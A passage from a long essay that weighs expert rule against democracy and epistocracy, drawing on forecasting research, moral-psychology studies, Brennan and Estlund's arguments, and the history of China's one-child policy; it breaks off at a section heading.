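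Other studies have found that philosophers have some advantages. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one in which philosophers did unusually well on sums with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than schoolteachers and other groups. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases, as they describe in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Some of these biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases slightly less than they affected laypeople. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the wider research, finds real but not strong evidence that irrelevant factors sway moral judgements.

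A committee would also have months to deliberate, and its members could reword the options for each other until the wording no longer affected their judgment. That would probably remove much of the problem the experiments found. It would not help if all the members started from the same mistaken view, because they would give the same wrong answer whatever the wording.

### Whether ethicists behave better

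Philosophers have also studied how well ethicists live up to their views. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about eight matters, such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and keeping in touch with their mothers. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views. But an earlier write-up, Schwitzgebel's *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), reports that they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. For example, 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of those outside philosophy, a difference that chance could explain.

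Besides asking the professors about their behavior, the researchers sent them emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies. BioEdge reports that ethicists answered 62% of the messages and non-philosophers 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64% of these.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, as Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) recounts. On nearly every issue, ethicists again behaved no better than the other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat.

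Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether such findings undermine moral expertise. She replied that nobody doubts a doctor's medical knowledge because he smokes outside the hospital. She is right, so these surveys are weak evidence about whether ethicists know more. They are better evidence about fidelity, and they give reason to doubt that people will use power well because they have studied ethics. However, the behaviour in question was minor, and none of it involved governing a country.

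### Forecasting politics

The best evidence on foresight began with the American psychologist Philip Tetlock. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected their predictions over almost twenty years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The blogger ayjay (2010) quotes a passage that gives 82,361, nearly three times as many, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately.

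Tetlock found no subject on which the experts clearly did better than simple rules, such as predicting that whatever had been happening would continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subjects than well-informed people from other fields. But Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did even worse than the experts. Knowledge was therefore of some use, and the study supports using simple rules much more than it supports asking the public.

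According to Slate Star Codex, a small group of experts in the study did a little better than chance. Tetlock called them foxes, after an old fable in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. The hedgehogs, who explained everything by a single theory, did worse. This is a bad sign for rulers with a grand plan for human development, since they are more likely to be hedgehogs.

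Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services held a tournament in which five teams forecast political events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes how it worked. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between each probability and what happened, then adding the results. If you give an event an 80% chance and it happens, you score

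(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08.

If it doesn't happen, you score 1.28. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, so an average below 0.5 is a sign of skill.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, which drew on thousands of volunteers. They gave the name superforecasters to the top 2% of volunteers from the first year. About 70% of these stayed in the top 2% the next year, whereas luck alone would have kept about 2% of them there. Working together in teams helped them, but most of their advantage seems to have been skill. People often claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of that gap to a better method of combining the volunteers' forecasts.

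People can therefore meet the identification condition on questions like these by scoring judgements against what later happens. They can't score the judgement that 150-year lives would be good, because no later event could settle whether to enter a 1 or a 0 in the calculation.

### How accuracy falls with time

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But the experts in Tetlock's first study did little better than chance on events about five years away.

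Some subjects change slowly enough for longer forecasts to be worth making. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Population is also fairly predictable for a few decades, since most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. In 1958 the United Nations projected that there would be about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Such accuracy may make people too ready to trust longer projections, such as the century-long ones behind China's one-child policy.

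Experts can also misjudge how fast their own field is moving. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has been asking AI specialists and superforecasters about the technology's future. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent results on standard tests that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The experts could still be right about the wider effects, because high test scores may take years to change how people live. But anyone planning human development has to guess what technology will make possible, and in this case the people who knew most about a technology seem to have guessed too low.

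### Recognising wisdom

Tetlock also found that the experts whom journalists consulted most often were, if anything, less accurate than the others. A hedgehog with one big idea gives a confident answer that is easy to quote, while a fox adds qualifications. A committee that the public chose from experts it had heard of might do worse than one drawn at random from the whole profession.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared moral advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times, with advice from GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice each gave on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy,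 thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

These ratings are good evidence of what people like to read, but not of which advice was right. The researchers had no list of correct answers, so a rating for correctness shows only whether the reader agreed with the advice. If most readers share a mistaken view, an adviser who shares it will get higher marks than one who tries to correct it. Readers in a slave-owning town, for example, would have given low ratings to an abolitionist's advice about slavery.

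Style may also have affected the ratings. The British Psychological Society describes a similar study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, in which 286 people read ten pairs of moral assessments and tended to rate the program's as more virtuous and intelligent than those written by university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes this preference to the program's writing style. Style is a less obvious explanation for Appiah's result, because he writes much better than most students. But a columnist also writes to interest his readers, which may lower his ratings for trustworthiness.

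*Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues that accurately predicting what people in general think would not make the program a good judge. Similarly, a system that perfectly predicted how people answer sums would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and this would not make it good at mathematics. GPT-4o may not even predict opinion accurately. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared predictions from GPT-4o and another model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together, but they differed clearly in 52 of the situations.

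Psychologists have found that people whose forecasts are closest to the group's average are often among the most accurate, which offers a promising way to identify good forecasters before the results are known. The method works because group members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out in the average. It would be a poor way to choose moral experts, because whole societies have made the same moral mistake at once, and it would have ranked the first opponents of slavery near the bottom.

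### Judgements about centuries

Nobody has scored a forecast about the next two centuries, and even a fifty-year test would be hard to finish in time to use the results. A test would also need many questions. If one adviser is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and another is only guessing, it takes about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard. Those questions have to be independent, which is difficult when they all concern humanity's future, because a single wrong guess about birth rates could make dozens of answers wrong.

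Pierson and Gibert suggested to McGrath that we could test moral judgement by looking for people in history who were ahead of their time and asking what they had in common. Jeremy Bentham took animal suffering seriously long before most people did, and Mill argued for women's equality. Both were utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness or suffering they cause. McGrath agreed that this counts in favour of utilitarianism if other schools of thought have a worse record.

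But people remember the successes, as they do with autocrats and economic growth. Mill was right about women but also defended despotism in India. In the early twentieth century, many educated people supported eugenics and thought they were ahead of their time. A fair test would have to include every confident reformer, even the forgotten ones. It would also have to judge them by today's values, which the successful reformers helped to form.

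A committee could still take the tests that exist. Its members could publish forecasts of what each policy would do in one, three and ten years, and outsiders could score them. Outsiders could also ask members the same moral question in different wordings, some months apart, and see whether their answers changed. Someone who is badly wrong about a policy's first ten years is unlikely to be right about its second century. If the public could remove members, it could therefore replace those who did worst while many of their decisions were still reversible.

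## Giving more power to those who know more

A country could test its voters instead of a committee. Epistocracy gives more political power to those who know more. Its best-known modern defender is the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016). He would keep elections, parties and constitutions much as they are but reduce the power of badly informed voters. His proposal is milder than Plato's because millions of people might pass the test, and they could still vote out a government.

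### A right to competent decisions

Brennan's argument starts from how little most voters know. If a better government would be worth $10,000 to you, and your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, then voting well is worth a tenth of a cent to you, which is too little to justify an evening of reading about tax policy. Voters' mistakes also tend to be in the same direction. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that voters are systematically wrong about which economic policies would get them what they want. He also cites Andrew Healy's finding that voters punish governments for bad weather.

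Ignorance does not by itself make voting unjust, so Brennan also compares voters to juries. One jury pays no attention to the trial, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. None has the right to imprison the defendant, even if he is guilty or the jury decided all its other cases well. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously alter their prospects, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision, and he calls this the competence principle. Governments make such decisions all the time, and voters choose governments. An innocent minority therefore has the same complaint against an ignorant majority as the defendant has against the jury.

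The comparison is good, but knowing facts is different from voting well. Brennan himself imagines a woman, Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever and reasonable sister. Sally might vote competently and still fail any exam.

The competence principle also gives less support to an expert committee than it seems to. Brennan says it only keeps incompetent people out of power and does not entitle experts to rule. Tetlock's experts had trouble predicting events even five years ahead. If nobody can judge competently what effects a policy will have in two centuries, the principle counts against anyone who imposes such a policy by force, including experts.

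### Exams, vetoes and simulated voters

The simplest scheme would require people to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before they could vote, much as drivers must pass a driving test. Brennan would let anyone take it, regardless of age. A gentler version, like Mill's proposal, gives extra votes to those who pass. Mulligan, in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, similarly wants to give as many people as possible a vote, weighted by their competence.

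Another scheme in *Against Democracy* uses statistics to simulate an informed electorate. Everyone votes, takes a short test and records details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the test. The political scientist Scott Althaus has used a similar method to estimate what an "enlightened" American public would want.

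Suppose a town is voting on a new clinic, and 60% of its people are poor and 40% are rich. Only 20% of the poor pass the test. Of the poor who pass, 70% support the clinic, compared with 40% of those who fail. Among the rich, 60% pass, and support for the clinic is 35% both among those who pass and among those who fail.

| Whose votes count | Support for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 42% |
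| Only those of people who pass | 47% |
| Those of the simulated electorate | 56% |

If only people who pass can vote, two-thirds of voters are rich and the clinic loses. The simulation restores the poor to 60% of the electorate and assumes they would all vote like the poor people who passed, so the clinic wins.

That assumption may be wrong. Poor people who pass may have steadier jobs or better health than those who fail, and this could explain their votes better than their knowledge does. Ingham and Wiens argue more generally in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. Most of the town would also have to accept being overruled by a statistical model that few of them could check.

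Someone also has to write the test. Southern American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965. Brennan accepts that parties and interest groups would try to control the exam, and that nobody knows whether an exam would improve decisions. He suggests trying it first in one relatively honest state, such as New Hampshire.

His expert veto is easier to defend. Everyone votes and parliament makes the laws, but a council of people who have passed a demanding exam can block laws, though not pass them. Governments already give some expert bodies more power than this. Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, defends rule by such bodies on particular subjects, arguing that they solve some urgent problems better than ordinary democratic decision-making. An expert committee might be best at recognising a plainly bad course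 before others do, and a veto suits that task. The drawback is that a veto protects existing law. In 1925, for example, a council of eminent biologists might have blocked the repeal of laws that allowed compulsory sterilisation.

### People who have no vote yet

At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, roughly 26 billion people will be born in the next two centuries, more than three times as many as are alive now. Decisions about population and heredity will affect them most, but they have no say in those decisions. They also can't vote against a politician who borrows money that they must repay.

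A defender of expert rule has a serious argument against leaving long-run decisions to voters. Today's electorate already acts as guardian for future people, who far outnumber it and cannot remove it. The defender can say that these people will have guardians whatever we do, and that they would be better off with well-informed ones.

But experts do not answer to future people either. A committee's members belong to the present generation, and present governments appoint and pay them. Not having to win the next election removes one reason for members to neglect the people of 2200, but it doesn't give them a reason to serve those people. The people of 2200 can't complain to the committee or dismiss its members, just as they can't vote out a parliament.

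Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the power to demand information and comment on bills. It left the post empty when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006 and later abolished it. Such a watchdog lasts only while current politicians tolerate it, but if they could not abolish it, nobody alive could correct it. Wales has had a similar commissioner since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. That seems roughly the right amount of power, because a good adviser can point out harms to future people without becoming another ruler they did not choose.

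### What Dahl's guardians would have to know

*Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) sets out the case for guardianship before criticising it. In an essay drawn from a book on nuclear weapons, Dahl explains that guardians would need moral understanding of the public good, practical knowledge of how to achieve it, and the will to pursue it. Even in nuclear strategy, which looks ideal for experts because it is highly technical and a mistake could kill millions, physicists and generals know no more than other people about how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill to deter an attack.

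Dahl argues that almost every important policy requires judgements about both ends and means at once, which makes it hard to leave the ends to the public and the means to experts. Suppose one policy would certainly do some good, while another would probably do much more but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster. Experts may be able to estimate the chance of disaster, but whether it is worth taking depends on how much people should risk for a larger gain.

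Dahl also thinks that adults are normally the best judges of their own interests, so anyone who wants to decide for them bears the burden of proof. This is a strong argument against letting a small body of specialists decide, since they might be excellent at demography and poor at everything else. It is weaker against Brennan, because an exam would leave the decision with a large part of the public, and the rest may lack moral understanding too.

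### "Who made you boss?"

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) explains in more detail why being politically wiser than other people does not make anyone their boss. A doctor's right to treat you comes mainly from your consent, but most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification.

Estlund holds that this justification must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A Nazi's objection does not count, and neither does a crazy one, but a mistaken view can still count. Suppose the pope knows the will of God. Atheists who doubt this would be wrong, but they would still have a fair complaint if the government forced them to obey laws that rest on Catholic doctrine alone. Estlund thinks any list of the politically wise would give its doubters the same complaint.

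Reasonable people can also doubt that majorities decide well, which seems to count against democracy too. Estlund replies that majority rule subjects the minority to the majority in each decision, but unequal votes also subject some people to others permanently. This extra inequality needs its own justification, and without one, equal votes are the default.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) think that this contrast is too simple, because elected representatives already have far more power than other citizens. They defend representative democracy as a special kind of epistocracy, in which well-designed elections put unusually competent people in office. If they are right, democrats have no general objection to giving able people more power. Democrats can still object that people who fail Brennan's exam can neither choose nor remove those who pass, whereas voters can do both with their representatives.

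### The demographic objection

Estlund's other argument is about bias. He agrees that a good education helps people govern wisely, but the educated may also have something in common that makes them govern worse. If most graduates are rich and white, for example, giving them extra votes may do more harm through their blind spots than good through their knowledge.

Officials could correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population in race, class and sex. Estlund imagines a critic who suspects that these graduates are still more racist than other people, in a way no survey can detect. Another critic merely suspects that they have some bias nobody has thought of. Estlund doubts that we can dismiss even this suspicion as unreasonable, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

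That seems too generous to the critic. If an untestable suspicion were enough to reject a rule, we could reject nearly any qualification for power, including the requirement that judges know the law. The objection is much stronger when the critic can name the bias and show how it would affect decisions, as Mill did when he accused Parliament of seeing strikes only as employers saw them.

Brennan answers by comparing a voter exam to a voting age. Most democracies exclude 17-year-olds because many are not ready to vote, though some are more competent than many adults. Reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line, and they could worry that older voters will leave the young with large debts. Yet most people think voting ages are at worst a minor injustice. He argues that a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the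 verdicts of incompetent juries. Even granting Estlund's objections for the sake of argument, he therefore prefers the exam as the lesser injustice.

An exam for voters differs from a minimum voting age in how people come to qualify. Nearly everyone who is 17 this year will be 18 next year, but someone who left a bad school at 14 may never pass the exam. People also agree much more about who is 18 than about who is politically competent. *The Democratic Duty to Educate Oneself* (2018) argues that no account of political competence could win reasonable agreement, and that exams for voters are therefore illegitimate.

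Brennan also expects that members of oppressed groups would fail the exam more often. He says the injustice lies in their upbringing and not in the exam, just as a shortage of surgeons from poor families would not make it unjust to require medical degrees. But a patient from a poor family still benefits from a qualified surgeon who wants the operation to succeed, whereas people who lose the vote because their schools were bad also lose one of the main ways to get better schools.

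### When many judges beat one

Estlund does not think fairness alone can justify democracy. Tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally, so if voting is better, this must be partly because people's opinions help to identify good decisions. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how likely a majority is to be right when many people vote, a result known as the jury theorem.

Suppose that three judges each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that they make mistakes independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. Adding more judges widens the gap, because their mistakes increasingly cancel out.

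The last column of the table adds a 20% chance that a shared error, such as a false report everyone believes, leads everyone to the wrong answer.

| Who decides | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right | With a 20% chance of shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 11 judges | 70% | 92% | 74% |
| 1,001 voters | 55% | over 99.9% | just under 80% |
| 1,001 voters | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

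A crowd of voters who are each only slightly more accurate than a coin flip can easily beat a good expert, but if each is slightly less accurate than a coin flip, the crowd is almost certain to be wrong. Errors that voters share also limit the crowd's accuracy, however many people vote. If that limit is 80%, an expert who is right 80% of the time and doesn't share the error would do at least as well as a million voters.

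The theorem requires votes to be statistically independent, a condition Estlund thinks people often misunderstand. Two voters who never speak to each other may still make the same mistakes because they grew up alike. Voters can also listen to the same commentator and remain independent, if they are good enough at judging when to ignore him. Estlund is more worried about the assumption that voters do better than chance. When Democrats and Republicans in Congress regularly vote against each other, they can't both be right more than half the time.

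The meaning of "better than chance" is also unclear. Suppose a country can ban a life-extending treatment, sell it or give it to everyone. A voter who guesses has a one in three chance of choosing the best option. If voters decide only whether to ban the treatment, a guess is right half the time, though the voter knows no more than before. Estlund concludes that nobody can simply assume that voters pass the theorem's threshold.

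A related argument, the "miracle of aggregation", holds that a majority can be right even if only a few voters are informed. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 voters toss coins and the other 200 know the answer. The coin-tossers' votes roughly cancel out, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the 9,800 has a 52% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is right less than 3% of the time. Caplan and Althaus found that voters' mistakes lean in particular directions, which is therefore a bigger problem for the argument than ignorance alone would be.

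None of this supports rule by one person. A committee of eleven able people would usually judge better than its best member, provided they did not all make the same mistakes. If they had studied at the same universities and read the same journals, adding another eleven like them would help very little.

### Diversity against ability

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. They simulated a ring of 2,000 places, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver had three different step lengths, chosen from 1 to 12. One with steps of 2, 5 and 11 would check the places that far ahead, move whenever it found a higher value, and stop when none of its steps led to a higher value. In a group, when one member got stuck, the next began from the same place, and they continued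 until no member could find a higher value.

Hong and Page first tested every problem-solver alone, then compared the ten best as a group with ten chosen at random. The ten best reached an average value of about 92.6, and the random ten about 94.5. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random group was more likely to include someone who could move on.

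The political theorist Hélène Landemore made this result central to her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). One of her examples is a footbridge in New Haven, Connecticut, where people were being mugged. Residents and officials improved on each other's suggestions until they settled on solar-powered lamps. She argues that nobody can know in advance which problems politics will bring or whose experience will help, so the safest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. Where that would make discussion impossible, she favours choosing representatives by lot. This answers the identification problem because a society that includes everyone does not have to find its wisest members first.

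Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized in 2014. The theorem assumes that no individual always finds the best answer, but that whenever anyone gets stuck on a worse one, someone in the population can improve on it. A large enough random group will therefore contain the people it needs to find the best answer. But the group of the "best" ends up consisting of copies of one problem-solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson said that this made the conclusion trivial, and she found errors in the theorem as stated. She also argued that the simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

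Her point about the theorem is hard to answer, since its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Defenders have had more success with the simulation. Daniel Singer, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2019 that random groups succeed because their members use a variety of steps, and that choosing members at random is only one way to get that variety. The same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others varied the randomness of the values around the ring and found that the result depends heavily on it. When neighbouring places have similar values, skill on one problem carries over to the next, and a group of the best can beat a random group.

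This suggests that diversity matters most where expertise transfers badly from one problem to another. Expertise may well transfer badly to long-run human development, since nobody has practised it. But the argument supports a varied group more than universal suffrage. Brennan could accept the simulation and still choose a varied group from the people who pass his exam. Landemore would have to show that the people who fail it would add something the group lacked, which is plausible for school design but less so for interest rates.

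### Questions about ultimate values

Everyone on the New Haven footbridge wanted fewer muggings, and every member of the group in the simulation agrees about which places are higher. People with different ultimate values don't agree on what counts as better. If one person wants very long lives and another wants a world that the young keep renewing, a proposal that looks like an improvement to the first may look like a step backwards to the second. Diversity then gives the group more views about what to aim for, with no way to choose among them.

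The jury theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer. If Berlin's pluralism is true and neither of two courses is better, it makes no sense to say that a voter has a 55% chance of choosing the right one. If there is a right answer, we still can't tell whether voters are more or less than 50% likely to choose it. In a large electorate, a majority of about 55% could mean that each voter is 55% likely to be right and the majority is right, or that each is 45% likely to be right and the majority is wrong.

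Mistakes about values are also unlikely to be independent, because people learn their values from the same families, schools and religions. Asking more people therefore does little to correct these mistakes.

Epistocracy has the same difficulties. Examiners can test whether someone understands inflation, but they cannot test whether someone is right about how many people there should be unless they already know the answer. Brennan also wants to keep morally unreasonable people out of power, which requires a standard of reasonableness that does not merely reflect the examiners' culture. Van der Haak argues in *The Incompatibility of Moral Relativism and Brennan's Argument for Epistocracy* that relativists therefore cannot accept Brennan's case.

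*Against Democracy* also discusses a scheme in which citizens vote only on aims and experts choose the policies. This works fairly well if the aim is low inflation. But suppose citizens vote for longer and healthier lives, and experts decide that the best way to achieve them is to alter human heredity. The alteration might also make people more cautious or less interested in having children. The experts would then have changed what later citizens vote for, although the voters had asked only for longer and healthier lives.

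## Two expert-led programmes: China's one-child policy and the protection of the ozone layer

China and the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol both tried a version of that scheme, in which politicians choose an aim and experts work out what it requires. In 1979 China's leaders wanted income per person to reach $1,000 by 2000, and a group of scientists told them this required limiting couples to one child. The Chinese government now pays parents to have children. In 1987 governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They asked panels of experts to report regularly on whether they were doing enough, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

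### Birth limits before 1979

The one-child policy grew out of an older policy, which *China's Population Policy in Historical Context* (White, 2016) traces to 1957, when Mao suggested that China should plan reproduction as it planned production. By 1972 Premier Zhou Enlai had authorised a family-planning bureaucracy, and local officials who already had quotas for grain and steel began to receive quotas for births. Under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", couples were to marry later, wait several years between births, and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside.

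The campaign was already coercive. Whyte (2015) reports in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* that annual sterilisations tripled to 5.3 million between 1971 and 1979, and abortions doubled to 7.9 million. The campaign also coincided with a very fast fall in China's fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have if current birth rates lasted all her life. The rate fell from about 6 in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. It was about 1.5 when Whyte wrote, so roughly 70% of the fall came before the one-child policy. Whyte says the rate in the cities had already reached about 1.5 by 1978.

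### Song Jian's model

The American anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has written the best-known account of how China settled on a one-child limit. Its central figure is Song Jian, a missile engineer with a doctorate from Moscow. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, a science adviser Mao trusted. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that the resources and self-confidence of defence science allowed Song to redefine the population problem and convince China's leaders that his solution was the only one. Demographers could not easily compete, because Mao's government had suppressed their field for most of the previous twenty years.

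Song used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. An engineer describes a missile by its position and speed, works out how each setting of the controls will change them, and looks for the settings that bring it to the target. Song described a population by the number of people of each age. Each year the survivors grow a year older and newborns fill the youngest group. In simplified form,

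births in a year = β × Σ h(a) × W(a)

where W(a) is the number of women aged a, h(a) is the share of childbearing that happens at that age, and β is the fertility rate. Song treated β as the control. Given the starting ages, the death rates and a value for β, a computer can run the population forward for a century. Marketplace (2010), which interviewed Greenhalgh, reports that the formulas were the same as those for missiles and only the inputs changed.

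Song's group calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each, and about 370 million if they had one. The arithmetic was sound, and demographers use much the same method. Song also claimed that the ideal population for 2080 was under 700 million, when China already had about a billion people. To calculate an ideal population, someone must first decide how well people should live and how much a second child matters to a couple. A missile engineer like Song knows no more about these questions than the couple does.

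Greenhalgh (2003), in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*, traces the policy's main ideas to Western science, especially the Club of Rome. The Club sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to warn that population growth would exhaust the world's resources. It is less clear how Song came across the book. The columnist Matt Ridley retells a story that a Dutch mathematician told Song about it over a beer at a congress in Helsinki in 1978, but *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* points out that Song's name is missing from the proceedings.

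### A century of constant fertility

The totals for 2080 depend heavily on the assumption that fertility would stay the same for a hundred years. A much simpler model than Song's, with a starting population of a billion and 25-year generations, illustrates this. Women need about 2.1 children each to replace their generation, slightly more than two because some children die young and slightly more than half are boys. At a fertility rate of 3, each generation is 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 1.43, times as large as the last. After a hundred years, or four generations, the population is 1 billion × (3 ÷ 2.1)⁴, or about 4.2 billion.

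| Children per woman | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.43 billion | 2.04 billion | 4.16 billion |
| 2.5 | 1.19 billion | 1.42 billion | 2.01 billion |
| 2.1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 1.5 | 710 million | 510 million | 260 million |
| 1.0 | 480 million | 230 million | 50 million |

The first two rows differ by half a child per woman, which adds 240 million people after one generation and more than 2 billion after four.

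If fertility instead changes over time, from 3 in the first generation to 2.1 in the second and 1.5 in the next two, the population rises to 1.43 billion, stays there for a generation, and then falls to about 730 million. That is close to Song's ideal, and the population never comes near 4 billion. The model is crude because it treats the whole population as one generation, whereas a real country with many young people keeps growing for decades after fertility falls. But China's fertility had more than halved in the previous ten years, so there was little reason to expect it to stay constant for a century.

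A projection like this can still be a useful warning about what would happen if nothing changed, but it is a bad basis for deciding what to force people to do. Swanson and Tayman (2025) note that the United Nations' middle projection has about 10.3 billion people in 2100 and a fertility rate of 1.84. By the same calculation, humanity would eventually die out if the rate then stayed at 1.84 for ever, but nobody should conclude that governments must now compel women to have more babies. Projections are also very sensitive to changes in fertility. In Harvard Gazette's *A close eye on population growth* (2012), the demographer Joel Cohen says that a difference of one child in world fertility would mean 10 billion more people by the end of the century. Engelman, in *Human Population Prospects*, warns that such figures look misleadingly precise and wants much more open discussion of the assumptions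 behind them.

### The advice China's leaders rejected

Song's starting figures were also weak. Greenhalgh told Marketplace that China had no reliable population data at the time, and the next census came in 1982, two years after the decision. One of Song's opponents, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Communist Party school in Shanxi province, argued in key meetings that many rural families would find having only one child unthinkable. He preferred a limit of two, with late marriage and a long gap between births.

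In 1985 Liang got permission to try this in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi. Its population grew more slowly than the country's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses. This was only one county, but it tested the policy in practice. The government let the experiment run for decades but allowed similar ones in only a few other places. Whyte also cites a study by Western demographers, published soon after the one-child policy began, which calculated that a two-child limit and a minimum marriage age of 25 would have kept China under its target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. That calculation assumed people would obey, so its result isn't directly comparable with that of a policy actually put into practice. China exceeded the target by more than 60 million even with the stricter policy.

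The leaders chose Song's advice. In September 1980 every newspaper printed an open letter that warned Communist Party members the population could reach 1.5 billion by the end of the century and asked for one child per couple. Law & Liberty describes the policy's designers as aerospace engineers who knew nothing about population studies but had enormous prestige because of their military research.

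A defender of expert rule can fairly say that China listened to the wrong experts, but its leaders faced the identification problem that Estlund describes. They were not demographers, so they could not easily tell which advisers were right, and Song's group had the most prestige and the most impressive mathematics. According to Whyte, however, the leaders began considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song started his projections in 1979. If they had nearly decided by then, the case is weaker evidence about how well experts judge and better evidence about how rulers choose among them.

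### Enforcing one child

Every couple now needed a permit to have a child. Officials had women examined regularly to detect unauthorised pregnancies, and pressed those who had one to have an abortion at once. White describes villages where officials forced women onto trucks and took them to the township for abortions and sterilisations. In 1983 doctors carried out 53 million abortions, sterilisations and insertions of contraceptive devices, more than twice the 1979 total. To meet their targets, local officials even forced sterilisation on women who had finished having children years before and were using contraception successfully. Greenhalgh's *Planned births, unplanned persons* examines another result, the large number of people born outside the plan. Many had no household registration, which made it hard for them to go to school or see a doctor.

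Chinese villagers resisted the one-child policy. They left home until a baby was born, bribed officials for permits, and sometimes attacked officials. They had reasons that the model left out. A daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married, so a couple without a son might have nobody to support them in old age. Hayek thought planners lacked this kind of local knowledge. In 1984 the government began letting rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

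Song's β turned out to be a poor control. A 1980 marriage law allowed women to marry at 20 and men at 22, earlier than local officials had been permitting. The average age at marriage fell by two years, many more couples started families, and fertility was higher in 1990 than in 1980. Fertility then fell below the replacement level in the early 1990s. Whyte attributes this decline mainly to economic growth, because higher incomes, schooling and city life also reduced family size in neighbouring countries that had no one-child policy.

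### How many births did it prevent?

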